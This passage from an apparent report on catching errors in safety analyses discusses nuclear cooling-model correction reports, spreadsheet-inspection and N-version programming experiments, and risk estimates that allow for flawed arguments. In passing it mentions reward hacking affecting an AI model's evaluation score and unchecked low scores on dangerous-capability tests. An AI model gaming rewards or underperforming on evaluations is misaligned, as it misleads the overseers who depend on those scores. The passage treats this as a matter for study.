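The company planned to finish new analyses in June 2002, sixteen months after the letter, because it intended to raise the power of both reactors and needed new calculations for that anyway. The rule requires the report within 30 days but sets no general deadline for the reanalysis, which depends on each plant's schedule.

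### The rack-up sheet

Owners list the corrections on what the industry calls a rack-up sheet. It starts with the temperature from the last full calculation, the "analysis of record", and adds the estimated effect of each later error or change. A short one for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, from Barstow (2015), in *Revised 2015 10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report*, comes to

1,626 + 69 + 63 = 1,758 °F.

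The 69 °F came from an error in a formula for heat passing into steam. The 63 °F came from a formula for how steam absorbs radiation, which the program applied at pressures beyond the formula's intended range. The report corrected a version sent four months earlier, which had cited a calculation that no longer applied to the plant's second reactor.

The sheet for a large break at McGuire, a two-reactor plant in North Carolina, has more entries. Annacone (2013) submitted it for the owner, Duke Energy, in *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46*. This version omits three further entries, which had no effect on the temperature.

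| Entry | Effect (°F) | Running total (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of record | | 2,028 |
| Heat from radioactive decay, in the random sampling | +8 | 2,036 |
| Correction to the uncertainty in reactor power | +20 | 2,056 |
| Temperature range of the emergency water | +59 | 2,115 |
| Input error that left a set of equations incomplete | +25 | 2,140 |
| Revised uncertainty for the first phase of heating | +5 | 2,145 |
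| Thermal conductivity degradation | +15 | 2,160 |
| New version of the fuel program | −75 | 2,085 |
| Increase in reactor power | +16 | 2,101 |

The last three rows are new in this report. Their absolute values add up to 106 °F, and their net effect is −44 °F. The five older corrections all raised the temperature, by a total of 117 °F. The margin fell from 172 °F after the original calculation to 99 °F at the end. Part of that loss was deliberate, because Duke raised the reactors' power and accepted a higher calculated temperature. The company's Catawba plant, which used the same analysis without the power increase, ended at 2,085 °F.

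Adding the entries is quick, but it assumes they don't affect each other, and in a real accident they may. An error that makes the cladding hotter also speeds up its reaction with steam, so a second error acts on metal that is already giving off more heat. Duke reported the first of these corrections in 2001, so by 2013 the official temperature was the result of one full calculation plus twelve years of estimates. Like the quick sum for the battery room, these estimates can't replace a new analysis, which is the only way to find the combined effect of the corrections.

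Annacone's letter also lists errors that left the temperature unchanged, a conclusion that in some cases rested on sample calculations and engineering judgement. One error was in a program that had room for only 3,000 curves from an earlier stage of the calculation. The file could contain more, and the next program might then use the wrong data. The owner had to go back through finished large-break analyses, and this extent-of-condition review found no temperature that the error had altered.

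### Thermal conductivity degradation

The 15 °F row in the McGuire table comes from an error that affected many plants. Uranium oxide conducts heat less well the longer it is in a reactor. Older pellets are therefore hotter inside at the same power, and when the water is lost they have more heat to release into the cladding. The analysis for McGuire and Catawba, which used models from the manufacturer Westinghouse, had not explicitly accounted for this. The NRC asked Duke to estimate the effect for the four reactors. Duke replied with a 30-day report in March 2012, and the NRC accepted the estimate that November.

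Other owners used Westinghouse's models too. Annacone describes an evaluation of small breaks at American plants that relied on a 1985 Westinghouse model, which found that the effect on those breaks was negligible. *50.46c ECCS Safety Assessment* (Messina, 2024) records that Westinghouse also re-examined the margins of a wider group of plants, taking into account the problem and the plants' accumulated corrections. This was a common-mode error, so comparing two plants' calculations would not have exposed it. Finding it took measurements on used fuel, or someone who knew about such measurements and asked whether the model included them.

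The McGuire estimates also show a practical reason not to offset one change against another. The cladding temperature peaks twice while water refills the core. The conductivity error added 114 °F to the first peak and 15 °F to the second, and the new fuel program lowered both by 75 °F. Together they raised the first peak by 39 °F and lowered the second by 60 °F. The sheet shows only the second peak, which set the official result. Anyone who saw only the net 60 °F drop would have concluded that the corrections made the reactor safer throughout the accident.

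Even so, the 15 °F entry combines two effects that partly cancel. As fuel ages, it loses conductivity, but the hottest rods also produce less power. Calculating the two effects together makes sense because both depend on the age of the fuel. But the rule does not specify how finely an owner must divide the entries, and the sum of their sizes depends on that choice.

### Oconee, Davis-Besse and the complaint about enforcement

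A large error can be harmless if the plant's margin below the temperature limit is larger. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes an error at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which the plant's owner reported in March 2012. The model had underestimated the peak temperature by 225 °F, but the corrected figure of 1,686 °F was still 514 °F below the limit of 2,200 °F. At Beaver Valley, an error of 34 °F would have been enough to exceed the limit. The threshold for an urgent report is fixed at 50 °F regardless of margin, so it triggers a report even for a plant with plenty of margin. A plant close to the limit is protected by the separate duty to act as soon as a corrected result exceeds 2,200 °F.

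That happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, according to Lochbaum. In January 2015, the plant's owner told the NRC about a mistake in the analysis. The corrected temperature was about 2,513 °F, which is 313 °F over the limit. The owner did not give the original temperature. If it was at or below 2,200 °F, as the rule required, the error was at least 313 °F, larger than any other in this section.

Lochbaum objects that the NRC imposed no penalty. In his view, the regulator is satisfied whenever an owner calculates a temperature below the limit, even if the result comes from a mistake. An owner who faces no penalty for a wrong answer has less reason to spend money on checking. He also writes as though owners need not tell the NRC about errors below 50 °F, but they do report those errors annually.

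The rule concentrates on what happens after an error is found. Owners must propose immediate steps if the corrected result breaks a limit, and the NRC may restrict a reactor's operation if the calculations do not meet its requirements. The rule sets no automatic penalty for an honest mistake. When the NRC assesses the whole fleet, its staff likewise use the corrected figures to work out whether each plant still has margin, and look further if it does not.

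One argument for this approach is that the NRC learns of most such errors only when an owner or a supplier admits to them, and a fine for every admission would discourage people from looking. But a regulator could still penalise late reporting and careless checking without punishing disclosure. Lochbaum's account is also one-sided. He does not describe what Davis-Besse's owner did after finding the mistake, so readers cannot tell from his account whether the reactor ran for any time without adequate protection.

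### Yearly assessments of all plants

Research on hydrogen in old cladding led the NRC to begin assessing the whole fleet. It judged that the plants had enough margin to keep running while it prepared stricter limits, and in 2011 it confirmed this plant by plant. Of 104 reactors, 65 met the planned limits without adjustment. The others needed new calculations or credit for pessimistic assumptions in the old calculations. Any later error report could make the 2011 figures out of date, so Clifford proposed that staff update them each year.

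The updates follow a fixed procedure, which Messina sets out. If a plant's corrections together lower the calculated temperature or leave it unchanged, its earlier margin stands. If they raise the temperature, staff have to work out how much more the cladding would oxidise, because the current rule requires owners to estimate only the effect on temperature. Staff use a deliberately crude temperature curve that rises to the peak, stays there for as long as the originally calculated temperature was above 1,600 °F, and falls again. They calculate the oxidation with the old peak and with the new one, and subtract the difference from the plant's margin. Real cladding would spend less time at the peak, so this method overstates the oxidation. If no margin is left, staff look for pessimistic assumptions in the old analysis, calculate more precisely, or contact the owner or the fuel supplier.

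The assessment adds the changes with their plus and minus signs because it estimates how close a plant is to the limit. The net change is the right figure for that, as long as the separate estimates are sound. An owner's report has to show whether the model has changed too much to trust without a new analysis, so it adds the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs.

Clifford (2021, *50.46c ECCS Safety Assessment*) and Messina counted how many reactors reported a change. Boiling water reactors make steam in the reactor itself, while pressurised water reactors keep the water liquid and have separate models for large and small breaks.

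| Model | Update | No change | Lower | Higher | New analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | 2020–2021 | 18 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Boiling water | 2022–2023 | 23 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Pressurised, large break | 2020–2021 | 52 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Pressurised, large break | 2022–2023 | 59 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Pressurised, small break | 2020–2021 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Pressurised, small break | 2022–2023 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

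Excluding the new analyses, the temperature rose in 19 cases and fell in one. The 19 increases are not all independent, since one mistake in a supplier's program can raise the figure for several plants. Owners may also save favourable corrections for their next full analysis. Still, the counts do not support the hope that errors in a safety model will average out over time.

These reports also come closer to giving an error rate than any collection of accidents can. In the update for 2022–2023, which covers about a year, owners of 95 reactors reported seven increases. But this is the rate at which errors are discovered, and the number still in the models could be much higher. An owner who never rechecks a model will have no errors to report.

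Messina found that every plant had some margin even under the stricter limits, which were still only proposed in 2024, more than twelve years after the first full assessment. For large breaks, however, 20 of the 64 pressurised water reactors showed margin only after new calculations or credit for pessimistic assumptions. The credits may all be justified, but the procedure requires a search for hidden margin when a plant fails and no matching search for optimistic assumptions when a plant passes. AI evaluators run the same risk if they investigate a surprisingly high score on a test of dangerous abilities but accept a low one without checking it.

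### Suspected errors at Department of Energy sites

Under the NRC's rule, an owner first estimates the effect of an error and must take immediate steps only if the corrected result breaks a limit. The US Department of Energy is stricter with its own nuclear facilities, such as laboratories and waste plants. Its rule 10 CFR 830.203 applies when the contractor running a facility discovers a "potential inadequacy" of the safety analysis, which can be just a well-founded suspicion. The contractor must then put or keep the facility in a safe condition and notify the department, without waiting for the recalculation to finish. It may lift any operating restrictions only after sending the department a safety evaluation.

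The battery-room sequence followed this order, in which making the situation safe comes before estimating the effect. The drawback is that the facility stops work for nothing when a suspicion turns out to be groundless. A power plant that had to shut down for each of the 0 °F errors in Duke's letter would seldom run. The stricter order suits places where a pause does much less harm than a mistake. Holding back an AI model that is not yet on sale is often such a pause, but withdrawing one that millions of people already use is much more disruptive.

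### What the reporting depends on

A rack-up sheet works because everyone has agreed on one output. A wrong water temperature, a missing equation and a faulty formula for steam have little in common, but engineers can express the effect of each in degrees and add them up. One drawback is that the rule requires no estimate for oxidation, so regulators have to infer it from the temperature. AI evaluators could list the corrections to a single score in the same way. A sheet for GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example, would have an entry in hours for reward hacking. But evaluators could not add those hours to a correction in percentage points on a test of hacking ability.

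The system also needs a numerical limit, because without one nobody could tell whether a correction matters to the decision. AI developers often describe their limits in words, as a level of help to an attacker or a degree of independence. A correction may then change a score a lot without anyone being able to tell whether the AI model has crossed the limit.

Each plant has a named owner who is responsible for the model and must by law report errors in it, even those that change nothing important. Duke, McGuire's owner, had to report the errors even though Westinghouse wrote much of the software used to calculate the plant's temperature. For an AI model, the natural equivalent of the owner is the company that releases it, even if an outside group wrote the test. Apart from some duties to revise AI risk reports, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a correction to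 an old score.

Duke could keep one sheet for twelve years because the reactors changed little. AI developers replace their models within months, so a sheet for each model would be obsolete before it had many entries. An evaluation harness usually lasts longer, and a sheet for the harness could list each error once, along with every model scored with the faulty version.

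## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

The reactor owners' reports cover only errors that somebody discovered. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need material whose errors they already know. They can plant errors in the material, or compare a program's answers with those of another program they trust. Where neither is possible, they can give several teams the same problem and see how much their answers differ.

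### Planted errors in spreadsheets

For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. A student working alone found 63% of the errors on average, and a group reported 83%, so the two extra students caught a little over half of what one student had missed.

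The meetings turned up no new errors, and one group left out an error that a member had already found alone. Merging the three lists without a meeting would have worked at least as well.

The figure of 83% is lower than it looks. If all the errors had been equally easy to spot, and each student had missed 37% of them at random, the chance of all three missing the same error would have been

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.05.

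If each student had a 63% chance of finding each error, independently of the other students, the groups of three would have reported 95% of the errors. They reported fewer because some errors were hard for everyone. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of finding each of six errors, but only a 12% chance of finding each of the other two. One student then finds 63% of the errors on average and three students together find 82%, almost exactly Panko's results. Ten such students together would find nearly all the easy errors, but would still miss each hard one 28% of the time.

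Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) reports that spreadsheet inspectors found close to 90% of typing mistakes and wrong cell references in short formulas. They found a much smaller share of these mistakes in long formulas, and a much smaller share of wrong formulas and omissions. Panko's *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a similar pattern in a study by Allwood, who watched students make 327 errors while solving mathematical problems.

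| Kind of error | Share of errors made | Share the students caught | Share of errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a step incorrectly | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Wrong method, or faulty higher-level mathematics | About 25% | 48% and 25% | 40% |
| Skipping a step | 9% | 0% | 29% |

These students were checking their own work, which is harder in some ways than checking someone else's and easier in others. But a second person would probably also overlook a skipped step, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The battery-room formula had such a gap, since it stopped at the temperature of the air.

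A group may also reject a correct warning. Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in teams and found that the teams often ignored a member who pointed out certain errors. They called these Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Merging reviewers' written lists at least keeps such a warning on record.

Panko's *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (2006) recounts an experiment by Galletta in which qualified accountants found only slightly more errors than other people. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than beginners but found almost the same percentage of errors. Developers' confidence in their own work was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In another experiment, the typical developer estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one.

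The spreadsheet in Panko's 1999 study was simple, and he expects lower detection rates for complex ones. He also made the students work for the full 45 minutes, while a busy reviewer might stop sooner. Software professionals do not clearly do better. Panko cites studies in which individual inspectors found about 40% of the defects in a program and teams found up to 80%.

One experiment with professionals found no clear benefit from larger teams. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* analysed 88 inspections by teams of one, two or four people, drawn at random from 11 experienced developers. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports that changing the team size and the number of sessions made no significant difference to the detection rate. But the results varied widely for reasons the experiment had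 not controlled, which could have hidden a moderate gain. The developers were also inspecting real code, so nobody knew how many defects it contained. Panko's work with planted errors gives firmer evidence that pooling helps, though on an easier task.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Reviewers can estimate the unknown number of errors in a real model from the overlap between the lists of errors they each find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies the method to software defects.

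Suppose Ann finds 20 errors in a model and Ben finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Ben has found 10 of Ann's 20 errors, or half. If he found half of all the errors, his 15 must be half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so an estimated 5 remain.

This assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error that Ann missed as one that she found. If both find typing slips easily and omissions with difficulty, the assumption fails. The same counts could come from a model with 40 errors:

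| Kind of error | In the model | Found by Ann | Found by Ben | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Omissions | 24 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Now 15 errors remain instead of 5. Nine of the ten errors that both Ann and Ben found are slips, and this large overlap makes it look as though they have found most of the errors.

Panko warns that the estimate is too low if it ignores the different kinds of error. Estimating each kind separately corrects this here and gives 12 × 12 ÷ 9 = 16 slips and 8 × 3 ÷ 1 = 24 omissions. But the estimate for omissions depends on a single error that both Ann and Ben found. If they had two omissions in common, the estimate would have been 12, and if they had none, the formula would have divided by zero.

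Sorting the errors cannot help with mistakes that neither reviewer can recognise. Suppose the model contains ten more errors that only someone familiar with recent experiments on reactor fuel would notice, and neither Ann nor Ben knows those experiments. The true total rises to 50, but the estimate stays the same because none of the counts used to calculate it change. The estimate can also be too high if Ann concentrates on the first half of the model and Ben on the second, because their lists will hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly everything.

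For small teams, the main problem is underestimating the number of errors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several versions of the method on data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Ann and Ben would do best to treat their estimate of five remaining errors as a likely minimum. If five would be too many, they should inspect the model again, but even an estimate of zero would not justify stopping.

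### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming extends reimplementation to several programs. Programmers work separately from one specification, their versions all run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The theory assumes that versions fail independently, so two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 should fail together on only one in a million.

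Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch a missile against it. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

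The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. To see how often they should have failed together, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate:

chance that two or more fail = 1 − chance that none fails − chance that exactly one fails.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had been independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

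Voting still helped, though much less than the theory predicted. A single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while a group of three, in which two had to be right, failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed in about one case per million.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This is an omission, the kind of error that Allwood's students never caught. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That works in exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, so the cosines of two slightly different angles can come out equal. Both mistakes arose because programmers misunderstood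 geometry or computer arithmetic in the same way, not because of the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered them point by point:

- The critics called the work a casual class project with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had used students too, and that their own programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. One of their programmers, with more than ten years of professional experience, had made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as those of a student with none.
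- The critics also thought the problem too small to allow much variety, since the specification took only six pages. A later UCLA experiment used 64. Knight and Leveson answered that both programs were small by industrial standards, and that the longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.
- UCLA had found few identical faults in its own versions. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults cannot show that failures are independent.
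- One critic argued that several programs giving different wrong answers should not count as a failure of the whole system, because no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has failed too.

The last objection is partly valid for anyone checking a safety model before use, because two different wrong answers would at least show that something is wrong, whereas a flight computer needs a correct answer immediately. The best support for Knight and Leveson's main finding comes from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. According to their reply, a team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed these programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

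Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Their result mainly counts against claims of extreme reliability. Under American aviation rules, "extremely improbable" means at most one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates. The assumption would have to rest on argument alone, and they find the arguments too weak.

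Cost used to limit such experiments, but language models now write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many programs written to one specification. Programs written by the same model may share even more mistakes than programs written by different students, and several copies of one AI model used as auditors may share mistakes too.

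### Seismic software

Knight and Leveson's programs were a few hundred lines long. In *How accurate is scientific software?*, Hatton and Roberts compared much larger commercial programs that process seismic data, the echoes of sound waves sent into the ground. Oil companies use the results to map layers of rock. The four-year study covered about 15 packages by separate developers, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). Nine of them processed the same data with the same settings and mathematical methods, so they should have given nearly identical results.

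The packages' results diverged as the calculation went on, with the average difference growing by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. At that rate, the results would differ by about 5% after 20,000 lines. *The T Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) also reports that the packages agreed to six significant figures at the start and only one at the end. Two packages that agreed on 3.14159 early on might finish with 3.1 and 3.4.

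Hatton considered and rejected other causes before blaming faults in the software. The differences were not random, which gives his conclusion some support, because rounding usually produces small, scattered differences. Poor quality control is unlikely to explain them, since the industry's standards for software development were better than average.

The study had no trusted program to supply the right answers, so it measured disagreement instead of error. If two packages differ by 10%, at least one must be off by about 5% or more, but nobody can tell which. Because the differences were not random, averaging the nine results would not necessarily give a result closer to the truth.

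### Several teams, one reactor

Some safety calculations depend so much on judgement that experts can reach different results without any coding errors. In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, organised exercises in which several teams analysed the same nuclear plant. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* describes one in which ten teams studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They had to estimate the risk of dependent failures, in which one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up.

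Another European exercise concerned human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make a mistake. The teams' results varied considerably, largely because the organisers had not specified exactly which tasks to analyse. It took three rounds to get analyses similar enough to compare.

Suppose two teams estimate the chance that operators fail to start a pump, and both assume a 1% chance of error at each step. One team divides the task into two steps and gets about 2%, while the other divides it into five and gets almost 5%. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't explain the difference, because both teams did it correctly. AI evaluators can differ in the same way if they test the same model with different tools or token budgets.

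The later study that Forester, Dang and colleagues discuss in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study* defined the operators' tasks much more carefully. Thirteen teams predicted how operators would cope with two emergencies, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of feedwater. Fourteen crews then faced these emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Comparing the predictions with what the crews did could show whether a prediction was wrong even when the teams agreed, which comparing the predictions only with each other could not.

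With one exception, only one team used each method, so a poor prediction could have come from the method itself or from the team applying it badly. Forester, Liao and colleagues therefore gave each method to several teams in a follow-up at an American training simulator. A single outside review of a safety model has the same weakness as the original study, because nobody can tell how much its conclusion depends on who did the review.

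### When a second check adds little

Comparing two programs is a good way to find errors. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same case only about 2% of the time, so comparing their outputs would have exposed about 98% of the failures. This average depends heavily on one weak program that caused half of the failures, but even a much lower figure would justify writing a second program for an important calculation. Agreement between programs is less informative, because both can be wrong on the same case (a common-mode error).

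Another reviewer helps most when the first was hurried or found only some of the easy errors. Once a few people have inspected a model carefully, one more with the same training, documents and checklist will mostly find errors the others already found. A different source of information, such as a hand calculation or a measurement, is then more useful.

AI evaluators could measure how many errors their reviewers catch by planting faults in a copy of an evaluation harness, such as a wrong answer key, a missing file and a scoring program that accepts an empty answer. If two reviewers find the wrong key and the missing file but overlook the scoring fault, another reviewer with the same checklist will probably overlook it too. Running the harness with an AI model that always returns an empty answer would reveal the scoring fault at once.

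## How a possible error in the argument limits a low risk estimate

Even a careful review leaves some errors in a safety model. A small chance of such an error hardly matters if the model puts the risk of a disaster at 10%, but if the model puts it at one in a billion, the chance that the model is wrong is probably much larger than that. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out the consequences, mainly for disasters that could kill much of humanity.

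### The formula

A calculated risk is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk must also include the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- X means that the disaster happens.
- A means that the argument is sound, so its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct.
- P(X) is the overall chance of the disaster, which is the number a decision-maker needs.
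- P(X|A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number the analysts publish.
- P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the chance that it is flawed. They add up to 1.
- P(X|not A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is flawed. It may be small, because a plant can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad.

Suppose a company calculates a one in a billion risk that its chemical plant will release a deadly cloud of gas. Outside experts see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and think the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case. Then

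P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The overall risk estimate is then one in a million, a thousand times the company's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw in the argument, so refining the company's calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the overall estimate.

Now suppose that reviewers catch 80% of flaws, roughly what small groups managed with Panko's spreadsheets, and that the company rejects every argument in which they find one. Out of a million such arguments, 1,000 are flawed. The reviewers catch 800 of these, and 200 are left among the 999,200 that the company accepts. The chance that an accepted argument is flawed is therefore about 1 in 5,000:

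P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.0002 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000002.

The risk is now 2 in 10 million, still 200 times the company's claim. To reduce the risk from flaws to one in a billion, reviewers would have to catch 99.9% of them. Five reviews that each caught 80% would be enough if they missed flaws independently, but reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues used retractions from scientific journals to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Researchers estimated in 2007 that the retraction rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

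To estimate how often people make arithmetic mistakes, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get a dose right. In studies from 2005 to 2008, the median rate of drug errors was about 5%, and 15% to 40% of those were dosing errors, so roughly 1% to 2% of doses were wrong. Risk analysts probably calculate more carefully and have more time, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one mistake in every 1,000 simple calculations.

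These figures are old, and neither biomedical papers nor drug charts closely resemble a reactor calculation. The flaw rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. If a wrong formula in a cooling model counts even when the corrected temperature is still below the limit, flaws are common but mostly harmless. If only errors that overturn the conclusion count, flaws are rarer and more dangerous. Either definition can work, but the result is meaningless if P(not A) is based on one and P(X|not A) on the other.

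An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies more heat. A calculation error destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another required metric ones.

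The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, relied on an inadequate model. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Checking the designers' arithmetic would not have caught the omission. The case shows that experts can make such a mistake even when they know the stakes are high.

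### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, physicists examined whether it could destroy the Earth. One fear was that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays, which are natural particles, have hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

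In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent identified a gap in this reasoning. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of these strangelets would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Under the safety team's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival therefore did not rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000.

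The team published an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it "a comfortable margin of error", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article. After Kent's criticism, the team revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and dropped its judgement about what was acceptable.

Another group of physicists had calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth and Moon even in a universe where such disasters are common. Tegmark and Bostrom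 corrected for this and got a limit of one in a trillion per year. The new figure was lower, but it depended on further assumptions, including a model of when planets form, so the argument had more steps that could be wrong.

The concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was that it might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis in 2008 that gave no probability. Mangano later gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ (one divided by a one followed by forty zeros) in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Any believable estimate of the chance of an error in the analysis would be far higher.

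Ord and colleagues instead asked how low the chance of a flaw would have to be. There were 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, the overall risk could not exceed

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%. "Probing the Improbable" says nobody could assume such a low value without further argument, and concludes that the safety report should not settle the question. The paper calls for more evidence but does not estimate the actual risk. The LHC has since run without a disaster, which is evidence against a large risk, but we would expect the same result if the risk were one in a million.

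### Objections

The most serious difficulty is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate, and in the chemical plant example the answer depends on it almost entirely:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes that if an argument fails, one should go back to what one believed before hearing it. If a bug invalidates an election forecast, for example, the forecast no longer gives a reason to favour either candidate. By the same reasoning, an argument trusted at 99% can reduce an earlier estimate of a risk by at most a factor of 100. This works for a chemical plant, because the accident record of similar plants provides an earlier estimate. It helps much less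 with a new collider or a new kind of AI model, which have no such record.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Alexander adds the exception of a lottery with a billion players. A particular person's chance of winning stays at one in a billion even if the draw is rigged, since there is no reason to think that somebody rigged it in that person's favour.

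In *Advancing Certainty*, a blogger writing as Komponisto objects that an estimate of the chance of being wrong needs reasons too. Komponisto argues that scientists have found out why Kelvin was wrong, so his failure is poor evidence about a calculation made today. This is a good argument against taking an error rate from hospitals or the history of physics, but it is weaker against rates from the same kind of work. Learning from a mistake helps prevent that mistake, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain. American reactor owners, for example, still report errors in cooling models that engineers have been correcting for decades.

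The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint about debates on humanity's distant future in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He objects to giving a striking claim a probability such as 1% without evidence, because most such claims must have tiny probabilities. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom he criticizes, replied that his own 1% only illustrated how expected value works. The 1 in 1,000 in the table is also an illustration. Someone who argues that a flawed safety case leaves a 1 in 1,000 risk has to explain how the disaster would happen, and someone who argues for one in a million has to explain what would prevent it.

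Critics have also asked whether this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, because there is no plausible mechanism either way, and the two risks cancel out. Their own argument may also be flawed, but even a 10% chance that they are right to replace an estimate of one in a billion with one in a million gives a combined estimate of about one in 10 million.

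### A bound that assumes the worst

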